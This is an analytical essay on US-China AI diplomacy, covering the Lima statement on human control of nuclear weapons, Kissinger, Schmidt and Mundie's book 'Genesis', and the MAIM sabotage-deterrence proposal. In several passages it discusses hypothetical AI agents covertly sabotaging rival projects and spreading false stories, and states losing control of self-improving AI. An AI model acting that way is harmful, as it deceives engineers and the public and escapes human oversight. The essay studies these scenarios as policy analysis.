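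MacCarthy and Schonander explain why the two governments could agree to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons. Each already intended to do so for its own reasons, and neither made its restraint conditional on the other's, so they only had to negotiate when and where to say so. The Pentagon had stated the American policy in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. The Chinese Communist Party insists on absolute command of the armed forces and would hardly want to let a machine make its most important military decision. Musk's argument about the Party's fear of losing power works better here than it did for superintelligence, because Chinese leaders needed no opinion about future technology to see the point.

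The sentence also avoided the obstacles that had stopped everything else. It revealed no military secrets, did not affect the companies, and had nothing to do with chips. Kissinger's old worry about verification mattered less, since neither side would gain much by cheating.

Any limit on building AI systems would have run into all of these problems. A cap on the size of training runs would have preserved the American lead, so to Beijing it would have looked like the export controls in another form. Sullivan adds in his 2026 essay that inspectors can draw a fairly clear line between a nuclear power station and a bomb, but the same AI model can help with medical research and with killing people. He also notes that some people expect AI to be an ordinary technology that will take decades to spread, while others expect superintelligence within a few years. The Americans and the Chinese had disagreed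 about this in Geneva.

The joint statement at Lima is narrower than the Pentagon's 2022 policy, which keeps a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only the decision itself. Under its wording, a president who had ten minutes to act on a false alarm from an AI warning system would still be in control. Schmidt had worried about this danger in 2021, and the two governments did not address it. Sullivan also had no assurance that Trump, who would take office in January, would build on the statement.

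### What the unofficial channels can claim

The strongest claim that unofficial talks influenced the two governments comes from a former senior American official involved in the talks. Speaking anonymously in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, the official said that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results of the Woodside summit without Track II talks. The subject was so complicated, the official argued, that someone had to make officials on both sides comfortable enough to recommend it to their leaders.

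The dialogue had taken up AI around 2018. Its participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre. In one exercise involving two imaginary countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", an autonomous weapon belonging to one hit an aircraft from the other and killed the pilot. The participants realised that nobody would believe the first country when it blamed the algorithm. The former official thinks this persuaded the Chinese side that general principles were not enough. The group then drafted standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents.

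Some of the conversations were uncomfortable. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent and asked, perhaps as a joke, whether the other 25 per cent meant "One dead American?" The group met again in Thailand around the time of the official talks in Geneva. The American members met Pentagon officials before they left and planned to meet them again on their return.

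This group had a route into the Pentagon, and its account of how ideas spread is plausible. But the claim about Woodside is one participant's opinion of his or her own project, hedged with "probably", and no official has publicly confirmed it. The presidents also had other reasons to discuss AI that November. ChatGPT was a year old, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks earlier, and Biden had just issued his executive order.

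Brookings says, more modestly, that its dialogue with Tsinghua let participants examine new problems before governments had fully developed their positions. Sullivan calls Track II talks valuable but insists they cannot replace direct talks between governments. In his essay explaining how the Lima statement came about, he mentions none of the five men.

The influence of Kissinger's own circle is harder still to trace. For two years before his death, he and Allison ran a private seminar on whether anyone could restrain the most dangerous uses of AI. Its members included Schmidt, Mundie, Mustafa Suleyman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and James Manyika of Google. Allison credits it with insights in several books but does not describe it as a channel to China. Kissinger had long experience of such channels. According to Beijing Review (2023), a Chinese state magazine, he and Tang Jiaxuan,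 a former state councillor, chaired the first high-level Track II dialogue between the two countries in 2009, well before he took an interest in AI. Mundie's unofficial dialogue on AI is the most likely successor, but there is no public evidence that it shaped what happened at Geneva or Lima. Allison saw Xi in Beijing two months before the Geneva talks, but it is not known whether he raised AI.

The record is better for Schmidt, though it concerns competition more than diplomacy. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) describes how in 2020 he assembled a group to work out technology policy on China for the incoming Biden administration, and later turned his AI commission into a private non-profit. The commission's 2021 call for declarations of human control over nuclear weapons came before both the American declaration in 2022 and the Chinese one in 2024. This order suggests that the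 commission may have had some influence, but it was asking Washington to affirm an existing policy, and Sullivan does not credit the commission.

The essay probably did not start the negotiation that ended at Lima. If the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, American officials were working on it by mid-November 2023 at the latest, within about a month of the essay's publication and possibly before it came out. Kissinger and Allison had also not asked for such a declaration.

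The official record of Lima contains one phrase from the five men. Xi told Biden that "the Thucydides's Trap is not a historical inevitability", using Allison's term for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Xi had been using the term for about a decade.

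## "Genesis": Kissinger's last book with Schmidt and Mundie, 2024

While Kissinger was working on the arms control essay with Allison in 2023, he was also writing a book with Schmidt and Mundie. *Genesis* came out on 19 November 2024 (Axios, 2024), three days after the Lima meeting and almost a year after Kissinger's death. Much of it is about science, wealth and human nature, but its chapters on politics, security and strategy also explain how states might race for superintelligence and what they might do to each other during that race.

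### How they wrote it

In a talk at the Nixon Library in March 2025, Schmidt said that Kissinger led the writing and editing and finished the last chapter the week before he died, according to the lawyer Ralph Losey's review, *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*. The Washington Times (2024), which obtained an advance copy, reports that Schmidt and Mundie completed the manuscript after Kissinger's death, at his request. Both accounts can be true if Kissinger finished a draft and the others revised it. The title page of *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024) also credits Eleanor Runde, whom Smith, in his review *Genesis*, describes as the book's editor.

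It is not known who wrote which chapter. Coleman writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* that Kissinger hoped for rules like the nuclear nonproliferation treaties, while Schmidt and Mundie doubted that negotiators could keep up with the technology. That sounds plausible, but Coleman quotes nothing to support it, and the three men write as "we" when they give an opinion. Kissinger died before Geneva and Lima, so he could not have taken them into account.

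According to Losey, Schmidt introduced Kissinger to Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kissinger asked to test Anthropic's latest models, and Amodei told him to come up with a prompt. Kissinger asked for a new religion that would spread rapidly. Schmidt says Kissinger first fully understood the power of AI from the detailed answer. Schmidt and Mundie also had interests in the industry. CSIS's *Book Launch* (2024) lists Mundie as an adviser to OpenAI, and Schmidt disclosed in November 2025 that he had invested in Anthropic. Smith suggests that such interests may have made the book more optimistic. They matter most for its claim that only AI can manage some of the risks of AI, since companies like these would sell the AI used to do so.

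### Why each side fears the other's lead

The three men set out their argument about rivalry in a November 2024 Foreign Affairs article, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which shares passages with the book's chapter on security. They begin by saying that today's leaders believe a small tactical advantage could decide a future war and that AI could provide it. In the extreme case, they write, whoever obtained superintelligence first might logically want to guarantee that nobody else did, and the rival would expect this and be considering the same move.

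They call this an "existential security dilemma". In an ordinary security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbours feel less safe, and they respond in ways that leave everyone worse off. A state that falls behind in such a contest can usually recover, but here it might expect the winner to shut it out for good.

The article is less sure that anyone can hold such a lead. AI is used in many technologies, so a country may be ahead in one and behind in another. Larger models do not always beat smaller ones. A sudden breakthrough could reverse positions even when one side seems months or years ahead. The three men write that any advantage "as ordinarily calculated may be illusory". But this does little to reassure a government that cannot tell whether its rival's lead is real.

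*Genesis* predicts that governments will find it harder over time to judge how far their rivals' AI has advanced. Developers already train the largest models on networks cut off from the internet. They may later move to bunkers with their own nuclear reactors, stop publishing research, or publish false results to mislead competitors. The book's historical example is Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission and concluded that the United States was building an atomic bomb.

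The Flyorov story partly counts against the argument, because the silence revealed the programme. A laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing today would also attract attention, and so would its purchases of chips and electricity. But Flyorov learned only that a bomb project existed, not how close it was to success, and a government worried about losing a race most wants to know how close its rival is.

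In 2019 Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked whether fear of hidden weapons would make governments more inclined to strike first, and left the question open. The 2024 article is much gloomier. It says that nobody could blame governments for "maximum paranoia and suspicion", and that states at the frontier would put speed and secrecy ahead of safety. Leaders might fear that "there is no such thing as second place" and deploy AI too early, hoping to deter outside interference.

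This reasoning is fairly strong because it holds even if neither government is aggressive. But it requires leaders to believe that superintelligence is near and that the first country to build it would win permanently. At Geneva, the American and Chinese delegations had not agreed even that superintelligence was near.

### Sabotage before MAIM

The article describes how a country with superintelligence could stop a rival's programme without going to war. Its model is Stuxnet, the computer worm uncovered in 2010 that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. An AI agent could secretly damage a rival's project in the same way, leaving its scientists to waste time looking for faults. It could also flood the rival's media with false stories alarming enough to turn the public against AI research. Publishers Weekly's August 2024 review of *Genesis* mentions the book's warning about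 "supercharged computer viruses", so this part of the idea predates the article.

Schmidt had therefore published the idea of sabotage between AI powers before March 2025, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM. *Genesis* and the 2024 article are a better source for the idea than *The Age of AI*, to which Goldman traced it. But in the article, a country that already has superintelligence uses sabotage to keep others from getting it, while under MAIM, rivals sabotage a country that is trying to get ahead.

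The article also treats sabotage as another reason for fear, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues present the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. When the article mentions deterrence, it means a nervous government rushing its own AI into service so that others will leave it alone. Its account of hidden laboratories also poses a problem for MAIM, because a state cannot punish a bid for dominance that it has not noticed.

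Schmidt and Allison made some remarks closer to the later doctrine when they discussed the book at Harvard on 18 November 2024, the day before it was published. According to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), Schmidt said that a lead of only a few months could grow, because progress itself speeds up. Allison warned that a country afraid of permanent disadvantage might start a pre-emptive conflict. The article doesn't mention such an attack by the weaker side. It says that data centres are more likely than territory to provoke a war fought with AI, but not which side would attack them.

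### What order could follow

The article describes several possible outcomes. If governments remain in control of AI, one power could dominate lastingly, or several could reach a new balance. If they do not, the companies that own AI could form alliances and take over some functions of states. Models that anyone can copy could also let small groups, perhaps religious ones, govern and defend themselves. The 2023 essay had treated companies as something presidents needed to restrain, but did not suggest they might replace the state.

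Losey quotes Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie as believing that there will be several superintelligent systems and not "one supreme AI". They hope these systems will check one another and keep global affairs in equilibrium better than human statesmen have. This is the kind of balance of power Kissinger studied in his doctoral thesis on the diplomacy of Metternich and Castlereagh after the Napoleonic Wars, with machines as some of the players. It conflicts with the article's claim about the first mover, because a country that wanted to deny superintelligence to everyone else would be trying to prevent this balance. The hope therefore depends on that country failing or on several countries reaching superintelligence at about the same time.

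*Genesis* also suggests that people might accept AI as an impartial judge in security matters, much as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator. Schmidt says that Kissinger, who enjoyed the board game Diplomacy, found that AI systems could play it as well as he could. But a game's rules define what counts as winning, and Washington and Beijing cannot define that for AI. A couple can also choose a mediator who works for neither of them, whereas an American or Chinese laboratory would probably have built the AI. The other government would want to inspect it before trusting its advice, and Kissinger had always thought inspection would be the hardest thing to arrange.

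Rulers might become dependent on AI well before any of this. Connecticut Public (2025) describes a chapter that opens with the Spanish invasion of Mexico in 1519. The Aztec emperor supposedly took the Spaniards for gods, though many historians now doubt this. He accepted their advice, became their hostage and lost his empire. Kirkus Reviews' *Genesis* (2024) remarks that autocrats might welcome a machine that always makes the correct choice, and Schmidt said at Harvard that AI currently "benefits the dictator". But the Aztec story suggests that a dictator who comes to rely on advice he can't check could also lose power. The Chinese Communist Party would recognise this danger more easily than the sudden takeover that Musk described in Beijing.

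### Keeping AI under human purposes

The strategy chapter of *Genesis* discusses whether humans will become more like machines or machines more like humans. It considers implants and changes to human DNA, but finds such changes generally undesirable. It warns that a hereditary line of enhanced people could split the human race into groups, some far more powerful than others. It therefore argues that engineers should make machines more like us by building in an understanding of human nature and values. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie would prefer that nobody allow an AI more intelligent than humans to emerge until it is aligned, meaning that its aims fit human values. They do not think it is safe to train a machine to understand people and then hope it will respect them.

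Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie want to start with a definition of human dignity, which they think would help people decide how far to merge with machines and whether an AI could ever deserve similar dignity. They also believe no culture should dictate another's morality, so each country's machines would learn its legal, moral and religious rules, within some "baseline constraints" that apply everywhere.

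Under this plan, governments would need the legal power to stop a company from building a superhuman system, and a way to tell whether such a system was aligned, which nobody had in 2024. They would also have to write moral rules for machines, as China had begun to do by requiring chatbots to reflect the "Socialist Core Values". Letting each country choose its own rules makes an agreement easier, since Washington and Beijing would not need to share a morality. They would still have to agree on the baseline, the part that would protect each country from the other's machines.

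The plan's more serious difficulty comes from the book's own account of the race. A government that believes there is no second place will not hold back an unaligned system unless its rival agrees to wait too. The book's preference for alignment first, and its proposals for keeping AI under human purposes, therefore depend on the diplomacy it recommends.

### A less definite plan for Washington and Beijing

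*Genesis* still calls for US–China talks. According to Russia Matters, it compares them to the negotiations Washington kept up with Moscow during the Cold War. *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (Reiss, 2025) describes two proposals in the book. One is a supranational body that could license AI production facilities, refine datasets and regulate operations. The other is a protocol under which the United States and China would jointly manage AI's dangers.

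In their 2023 essay, Kissinger and Allison named an occasion for the first conversation, listed what the presidents should tell each other and proposed a group of scientists to prepare the next round. The 2024 Foreign Affairs article proposes no agreement and does not mention China.

Kissinger's support for the licensing body is also surprising. In the 2023 essay, he and Allison had rejected a global regulator because leading states would not subordinate their sovereignty, and a body that licensed American and Chinese laboratories would require them to do so. Perhaps "Genesis" offers the idea more as something to imagine than to negotiate. It says that creating a balance among competing states would take "a Herculean effort", and that humanity has a decade "at most" to get things right.

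Reiss, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, asks how such a body would punish violators and whether it would share AI with governments that wanted it for repression. He also doubts that other countries would accept a subordinate position forever, even if Washington and Beijing came to terms. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty partly answers that doubt. Most of the world accepted a lesser status under it in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament, and in 1995 agreed to extend it indefinitely. Smith reports that *Genesis* proposes distributing units of the wealth that AI models generate. That could be a similar inducement, though he describes it as a way to share the benefits fairly, not as part of a treaty.

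Schmidt was more specific at Harvard. He and Allison said the two countries could agree to keep decisions about weapons in human hands and to strictly control self-improving AI systems. They also called for international agreements banning weapons that make their own decisions. In 2021 Schmidt's commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could verify it. Russia Matters does not record him explaining how that problem had been solved.

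### Reviewers and defenders

Publishers Weekly called the advice to develop AI in line with humanity's "moral convictions" a "vague cop-out" and complained that the book relied on speculation with very little evidence. In a review also posted on the forum LessWrong, the blog Bayesian Investor (2024) called the book "frustratingly abstract and vague", said that many of its claims about current AI were years out of date, and found it hard to tell whether Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie consider human extinction worse than the end of democracy.

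The complaint about vagueness is fair when applied to the proposals. The book doesn't tell a government what to put in the baseline constraints or how to enforce them. The complaint is less fair to the argument about the race, which explains step by step why two cautious governments might both cut corners on safety. The charge of thin evidence is about half right. Stuxnet and Flyorov are real precedents, but Stuxnet's makers knew a great deal about the equipment at one Iranian plant. The claim that a superintelligence could secretly cripple a rival's whole AI programme is a guess. The outdated technical passages matter less here, since the chapters on security and strategy are mostly about systems that did not yet exist.

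Losey warmly recommends the book and calls it an "outline of solutions", but the passages he quotes on security are mostly hopes and questions. One is the question of how humans can speed up only the desirable paths for AI while delaying the others, which a solution would have to answer. Coleman praises the book's attention to the power of private companies, and the Foreign Affairs article supports his point. Barnes & Noble prints endorsements from Allison and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, but Allison co-wrote with Kissinger in 2023 and is hardly an independent judge.

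The Bayesian Investor review is mostly critical, but it makes a better case for the book than its admirers do. It points out that *Genesis* refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on the risk of human extinction from AI, without criticising them. It predicts that Kissinger's reputation will lead some political and military leaders to take the danger more seriously. The book appeared too late to have influenced the Geneva talks or the Lima meeting.

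## Schmidt's deterrence proposal of March 2025

Four months after *Genesis* came out, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a plan for surviving the race that *Genesis* describes. He wrote it with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and has advised Musk's xAI. Wang then ran Scale AI, which sells training data to AI laboratories and works for the US government. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) believe that the threat of sabotage against any state's bid for AI dominance, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), could postpone superintelligence without a treaty.

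Their strategy has three parts. The first is deterrence among great powers through MAIM. The second is nonproliferation. They argue that governments must keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, which they consider too unpredictable to deter. The third is competitiveness, which means building up a country's own economy and armed forces. They hope great powers will compete over chip factories and drones instead of over who gets superintelligence first.

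Schmidt and his co-authors most fear what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine a system that matches the best human researchers and works 100 times as fast. Ten thousand copies would do the work of a million people, and even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think a state that tried this at full speed would probably lose control of the result. They don't calculate that probability, and they note that nobody could test the later stages without risking disaster.

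Fear of losing could still push leaders to try it. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, reportedly would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or higher risk of catastrophe.

### The case against a Manhattan Project

Schmidt and his co-authors were also replying to an idea that had support in Washington. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI more capable than people. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, also spoke of being "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*).

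Hendrycks and colleagues imagine such a project, in which the government would use emergency powers over industry to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert, where leading researchers would try to build superintelligence. The compound would be easy to find by satellite and open to attack. Many of the researchers would have to be Chinese citizens, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. Excluding them would drive talent abroad, but the project would be hard to keep secret if they took part.

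Chinese leaders would then have to decide whether to wait. If the Americans succeeded, they could dictate terms to China, and if they lost control of their machine, China would suffer along with everyone else. The three men write that the project's supporters expect rivals to "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (the killing of everyone). The three men themselves think extreme escalation is the most likely outcome. Even a modest American success could cause a crisis, because Beijing would condemn the attempt whether or not it produced a decisive weapon.

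The original Manhattan Project did not face this problem because Germany and Japan did not know how far it had got, and the Soviet Union, whose spies did know, was an American ally. Hendrycks and colleagues cite later proposals to stop a rival. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it became too strong, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Fear of a rising rival made prevention attractive in both cases, but neither attack took place.

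They also reject lifting all restrictions on AI, which they regard as neither credible nor coherent on security grounds, and a voluntary moratorium, the kind of pause Musk had wanted in 2023. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that no one could verify a treaty. They conclude that without "the threat of force", states will break such treaties. Kissinger and Allison had also opposed a pause but then recommended talks, whereas Schmidt and his new co-authors start with a threat.

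### How the standoff would work

Suppose one government learns that another is close to superintelligence. If the other government keeps control of its system, it may develop weapons faster than anyone can counter them. It might find every nuclear submarine at sea, or build a missile defence that stops the other side from retaliating, and so end MAD. If it loses control, the system may threaten everybody. The government that is behind is therefore in danger whether or not its rival keeps control.

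This is the best part of the argument because it does not depend on a particular view of AI. A Chinese leader who doubted that AI would run out of control, as the Geneva delegates did, would still have reason to stop an American project, since he would expect the Americans to control what they built. Musk's warning to Beijing applied only if nobody controlled the AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues also believe that the threatened government could act, beginning with spying. It might then secretly sabotage the project so that it performed badly without its engineers knowing why. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack, then physically attack the facilities, though they think this would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. They compare the secret sabotage to Stuxnet, which Schmidt, Kissinger and Mundie had cited as a precedent a few months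 earlier.

The target could not easily protect itself. Building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and the three men put the total cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The owner would struggle to cool it or add more chips. A rival could still recruit someone inside or interfere during the years of construction.

In the last step, each government anticipates this and does not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues write that stability requires no "lengthy treaty negotiations", only that states recognise the position they are in. They compare this to how MAD "restrained the nuclear arms race". That describes the Cold War poorly, because the arms race went on for decades. MAD restrained the use of nuclear weapons, not their construction, while MAIM would have to prevent states from building the AI at all.

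MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state threatens to stop a project before it is finished, rather than to destroy a country after it attacks. The threat therefore works mainly by making success unlikely. It is easier to believe than a nuclear threat, because a leader would more readily order a computer attack than a nuclear war. It also makes failure less frightening, because a country whose project fails still exists and can try again.

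Although the three men usually discuss the United States and China, any worried rival could interfere. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that Russia may have more reason to do so than China, because it cannot compete in AI by other means. The United States would therefore have to consider Russia's fears as well as China's.

### Keeping the standoff stable

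Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They want states to agree, on the model of the ABM Treaty, not to bury or fortify their largest data centres, because even a rumour of fortification could convince a rival that it was running out of time to act.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that each side explain in advance how serious it considers different kinds of interference, so that a minor cyberattack is less likely to be mistaken for the start of a war. Under its proposals, states would improve their ability to disrupt projects without bombing them, and would put large data centres far from cities in case they are bombed. States would also keep advanced chips away from extremists, since the threat works only on leaders who care about the consequences.

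The most ambitious measure is inspection. Most data centres run ordinary services, and a government that cannot tell these from a superintelligence project might attack the wrong ones. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand access. They cite the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to look for military preparations. They also suggest that an AI inspector could examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was keeping its promises.

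A machine inspector could solve the problem Kissinger raised in 2019, that no state will reveal a method its rival could copy. A human inspector might remember a secret, but governments could design a machine that reports only yes or no. The three men call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". They do not say who would build the inspector. A laboratory would worry that the rival country's machine might secretly send the laboratory's code home, and the rival would worry that the laboratory had deceived it.

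Beijing and Washington would have to talk to do most of this. A standoff alone may not need a treaty, but a ban on fortification, agreed inspections and the joint off-switches that the three men mention are all arms control in the ordinary sense. Nolan describes the men as emphasising transparency and international cooperation. The plan includes both, but the threat of sabotage gives states their reason to accept them.

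Hendrycks and colleagues also intend the standoff to be temporary. They hope that AI will make countries richer and relations calmer, until several states can jointly supervise a slow process of AI improving AI and share the benefits. This goes well beyond the presidential conversation and joint group of scientists that Kissinger and Allison wanted in 2023. The paper covers it only in a short passage in the conclusion, which does not discuss who would supervise or how they would divide the benefits.

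### What exists already and what they recommend

Hendrycks and colleagues do not always make clear whether MAIM is a fact or a proposal. They write in the abstract that it "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, in the summary that states are "already approaching" it, in the introduction that it "could emerge", and in the answers to common questions at the end that it "may soon exist". In the section that sets out the theory, they call it "the default".

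IAPS distinguishes "descriptive MAIM", the claim that the standoff is the default state of affairs, from "normative MAIM", the claim that states should make it stronger and more stable. The sabotage ladder and the difficulty of protecting data centres are part of the descriptive claim, while the agreements on fortification, the remote sites and the inspections are recommendations.

The description is partly convincing, because large data centres are vulnerable and several governments have the skills to disrupt them. But deterrence also requires a threat that the other side knows about, and no government had publicly made one by March 2025. The three men partly concede this in a note to their comparison of MAD and MAIM, where they write that both will describe the situation "once MAIM is common knowledge". In 2025, governments shared a weakness that they might later turn into deterrence.

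They deny that they are calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and say that Cold War scholars who analysed MAD were not advocating nuclear war. This defence is partly fair, but they also advise states to expand their means of disabling AI projects, and suggest, as one measure of progress, the number of serious software flaws that could be used against a major project. In *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation*, Varun Krovi, director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm, calls the work "not a theoretical exercise" but "a call to action".

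In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja made the argument more carefully in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a threatened state would probably resort to sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. This version is easier to defend because it does not require the standoff to exist already.

### A worked illustration

This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the 2025 proposal. Suppose a secret project succeeds with probability s, in which case the country gains G. If it fails, for instance because a rival sabotages it, the country loses L. The threat of sabotage deters racing when the expected gain, s × G, is less than the expected loss, (1 − s) × L.

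If G is 100 and L is 50, the condition is 100s < 50 − 50s, so s must be below one third. A leader will race if he thinks his project has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, but not if he thinks it has a 25 per cent chance.

By the same formula, MAIM is a much weaker deterrent than MAD. If failure meant nuclear destruction, L might be 10,000, and the threat would deter anyone whose chance of success, s, was below 99 per cent. Sabotage destroys a country's project and perhaps some buildings, so L stays fairly small and the rival has to keep s low. If the leader thinks superintelligence would be worth 1,000, the threat works only when s is below about 5 per cent.

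The rival can keep s low only if it notices the project in time. Suppose the project has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if left alone, and a rival that notices it has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. If the rival has a 50 per cent chance of noticing, s is 44 per cent and racing is worthwhile. If that chance rises to 75 per cent, s falls to 26 per cent and racing is no longer worthwhile. The rival's ability to sabotage the project affects s just as much, but Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy, and the rival cannot sabotage a project it has not found.

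The calculation so far leaves out any loss from staying out of the race. A leader who suspects that his rival is racing will expect such a loss. If he puts it at 20, he will race unless s is below one fifth. Each government therefore needs to believe that the threat has deterred the other one too, which is a strong reason for the inspections.

The size of AI projects makes them easier to find. Schmidt told Congress that companies were planning data centres that would use 10 gigawatts of power, about as much as ten nuclear power stations produce. But *Genesis* predicted that laboratories would move into bunkers with their own reactors, and a rival that can see a building may still not know what is happening inside. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats MAIM as an alternative to racing because it would slow both sides down. The paper warns, however, that MAIM would become dangerously unstable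 if projects grew so resistant to other sabotage that only missiles could stop them.

### What the plan asks of China

The nonproliferation part is close to what Kissinger and Allison wanted, but much more detailed. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that records who receives each chip, and officials would check that the chips were still with those recipients. Chips could also report their rough location and stop working if moved to a forbidden country. The three men argue for controlling chips because computing power largely determines what an AI system can do.

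They also want companies to protect their finished models from terrorists, but do not ask them to keep out the best foreign intelligence services. They say that would take years and mean removing many foreign researchers. It would also make sabotage more likely, presumably because a rival that could no longer see inside a project would assume the worst. On their theory, the United States is better off if Beijing can find out that there is no secret attempt at superintelligence.

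They hope China will cooperate out of self-interest. The United States worked with Moscow and Beijing on weapons of mass destruction because it feared for its own safety, and if it began to guard its chips like nuclear material, China might do the same. Their example is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. But Russia in the 1990s was poor and accepted American money and experts, whereas China in 2025 was a rich competitor that suspected American proposals of being traps.

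Chips raise a sharper difficulty, because the Nunn–Lugar programme protected Russia's own materials, whereas the chip rules would also keep chips from China. The three men's example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that buys chips legally and sends them on to China. They want stricter enforcement against this, but they also write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If that is right, very effective export controls could give Beijing a motive for the sabotage they hope to avoid. They do not resolve this, and offer China nothing on chips in return for its cooperation.

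The proposal would still require China to leave its data centres exposed, accept some form of inspection, keep track of its own chips and stop its companies from publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist. For the last request, the three men invoke the convention banning biological weapons. This request may be the most realistic, since a man-made epidemic would kill Chinese people too. The restriction would leave most open models alone, so it is consistent with Schmidt's call in January 2025, reported by Nolan, for the United States to invest in open-source AI in response to DeepSeek.

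The competitiveness part of the proposal would require less of Beijing. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States and its allies to make advanced chips at home, because nearly all of them come from Taiwan and a Chinese invasion would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI. They also want easier immigration for AI scientists, and drones that do not depend on Chinese parts. Because massed drones near a disputed border could start a fight by accident, they recommend crisis hotlines and routine exchanges between armed forces. They would let machines make many small battlefield decisions but require human approval for serious escalation.

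*Genesis* had suggested an international body that could license AI facilities. Four months later, Schmidt and his new co-authors doubted that even a national licensing system could keep up with AI. They preferred to make companies partly liable if terrorists used their models to cause great harm.

### Whether Schmidt had changed his mind

Schmidt had been talking about deterrence for years. VICE's *Eric Schmidt Thinks AI Is as Powerful as Nukes* interpreted his 2022 remarks at Aspen as a call for something like mutual assured destruction, though he had proposed exchanging warnings rather than threats.

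Schmidt spoke to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, probably in early 2024. Jaworek, who works there, reports that Schmidt was alarmed because "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward". He still wanted a no-surprise treaty, but his new reason was that a secret test "could be detected and trigger a reaction". He did not say what kind of reaction. In 2025 he and his co-authors specified the reaction and proposed a theory of deterrence in which the threat of it would prevent secret projects.

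He also expected faster progress than he had in 2021. In May 2024, in Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, he predicted a new model every 12 to 18 months and profound changes within three or four years. If he was right, a treaty that took as long to negotiate as the Cold War ones seems less useful, whereas a threat can take effect as soon as both sides understand it. He may also have concluded from the Geneva meeting that talks were making no progress, but he does not say so.

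Schmidt had not given up on agreements, as his remarks with Allison at Harvard had shown. In the month the MAIM proposal appeared, he spoke warmly about Kissinger at the Nixon Library and credited Kissinger's writing with starting the discussion of what AI would do to government and society.

Competition with China was not a new theme for Schmidt either. Project Syndicate lists a column by him on AI and strategic competition with China from August 2021. In September 2022, weeks after Aspen, he presented a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project on how the United States could stay ahead, according to the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022). He had created the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, to continue the work of his AI commission. His 2025 proposal therefore added a threat to his earlier warnings and his ideas about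 agreements and competition.

Five weeks later, on 9 April, Schmidt seemed to contradict his new position when he testified alongside Wang before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to the official record, the committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), he said the industry thought superintelligence could arrive within a decade. "It is crucial that America get there first," he said. He was much more worried about China winning than about Taiwan. In the *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025) he wrote, "We are in a race, and we must win."

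In March he and his co-authors had written that their strategy moves the focus away from "winning the race to superintelligence". They argued that a country that tries to get there first invites sabotage, and that the resulting crisis could end in disaster. The two statements could be consistent if he wanted the United States to lead in AI generally without seizing a monopoly. Some of the written testimony fits that reading because it refers to "clear leadership", but the spoken sentence does not, because it was about superintelligence itself.

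Schmidt's audience may explain some of the difference. The hearing was about electricity, and a race is a better argument for power stations than a standoff is. But Chinese officials can read congressional testimony too, and if Schmidt tells Congress to get to superintelligence first, they have a reason to doubt that Americans would ever accept MAIM, the stalemate he had helped propose a month earlier.

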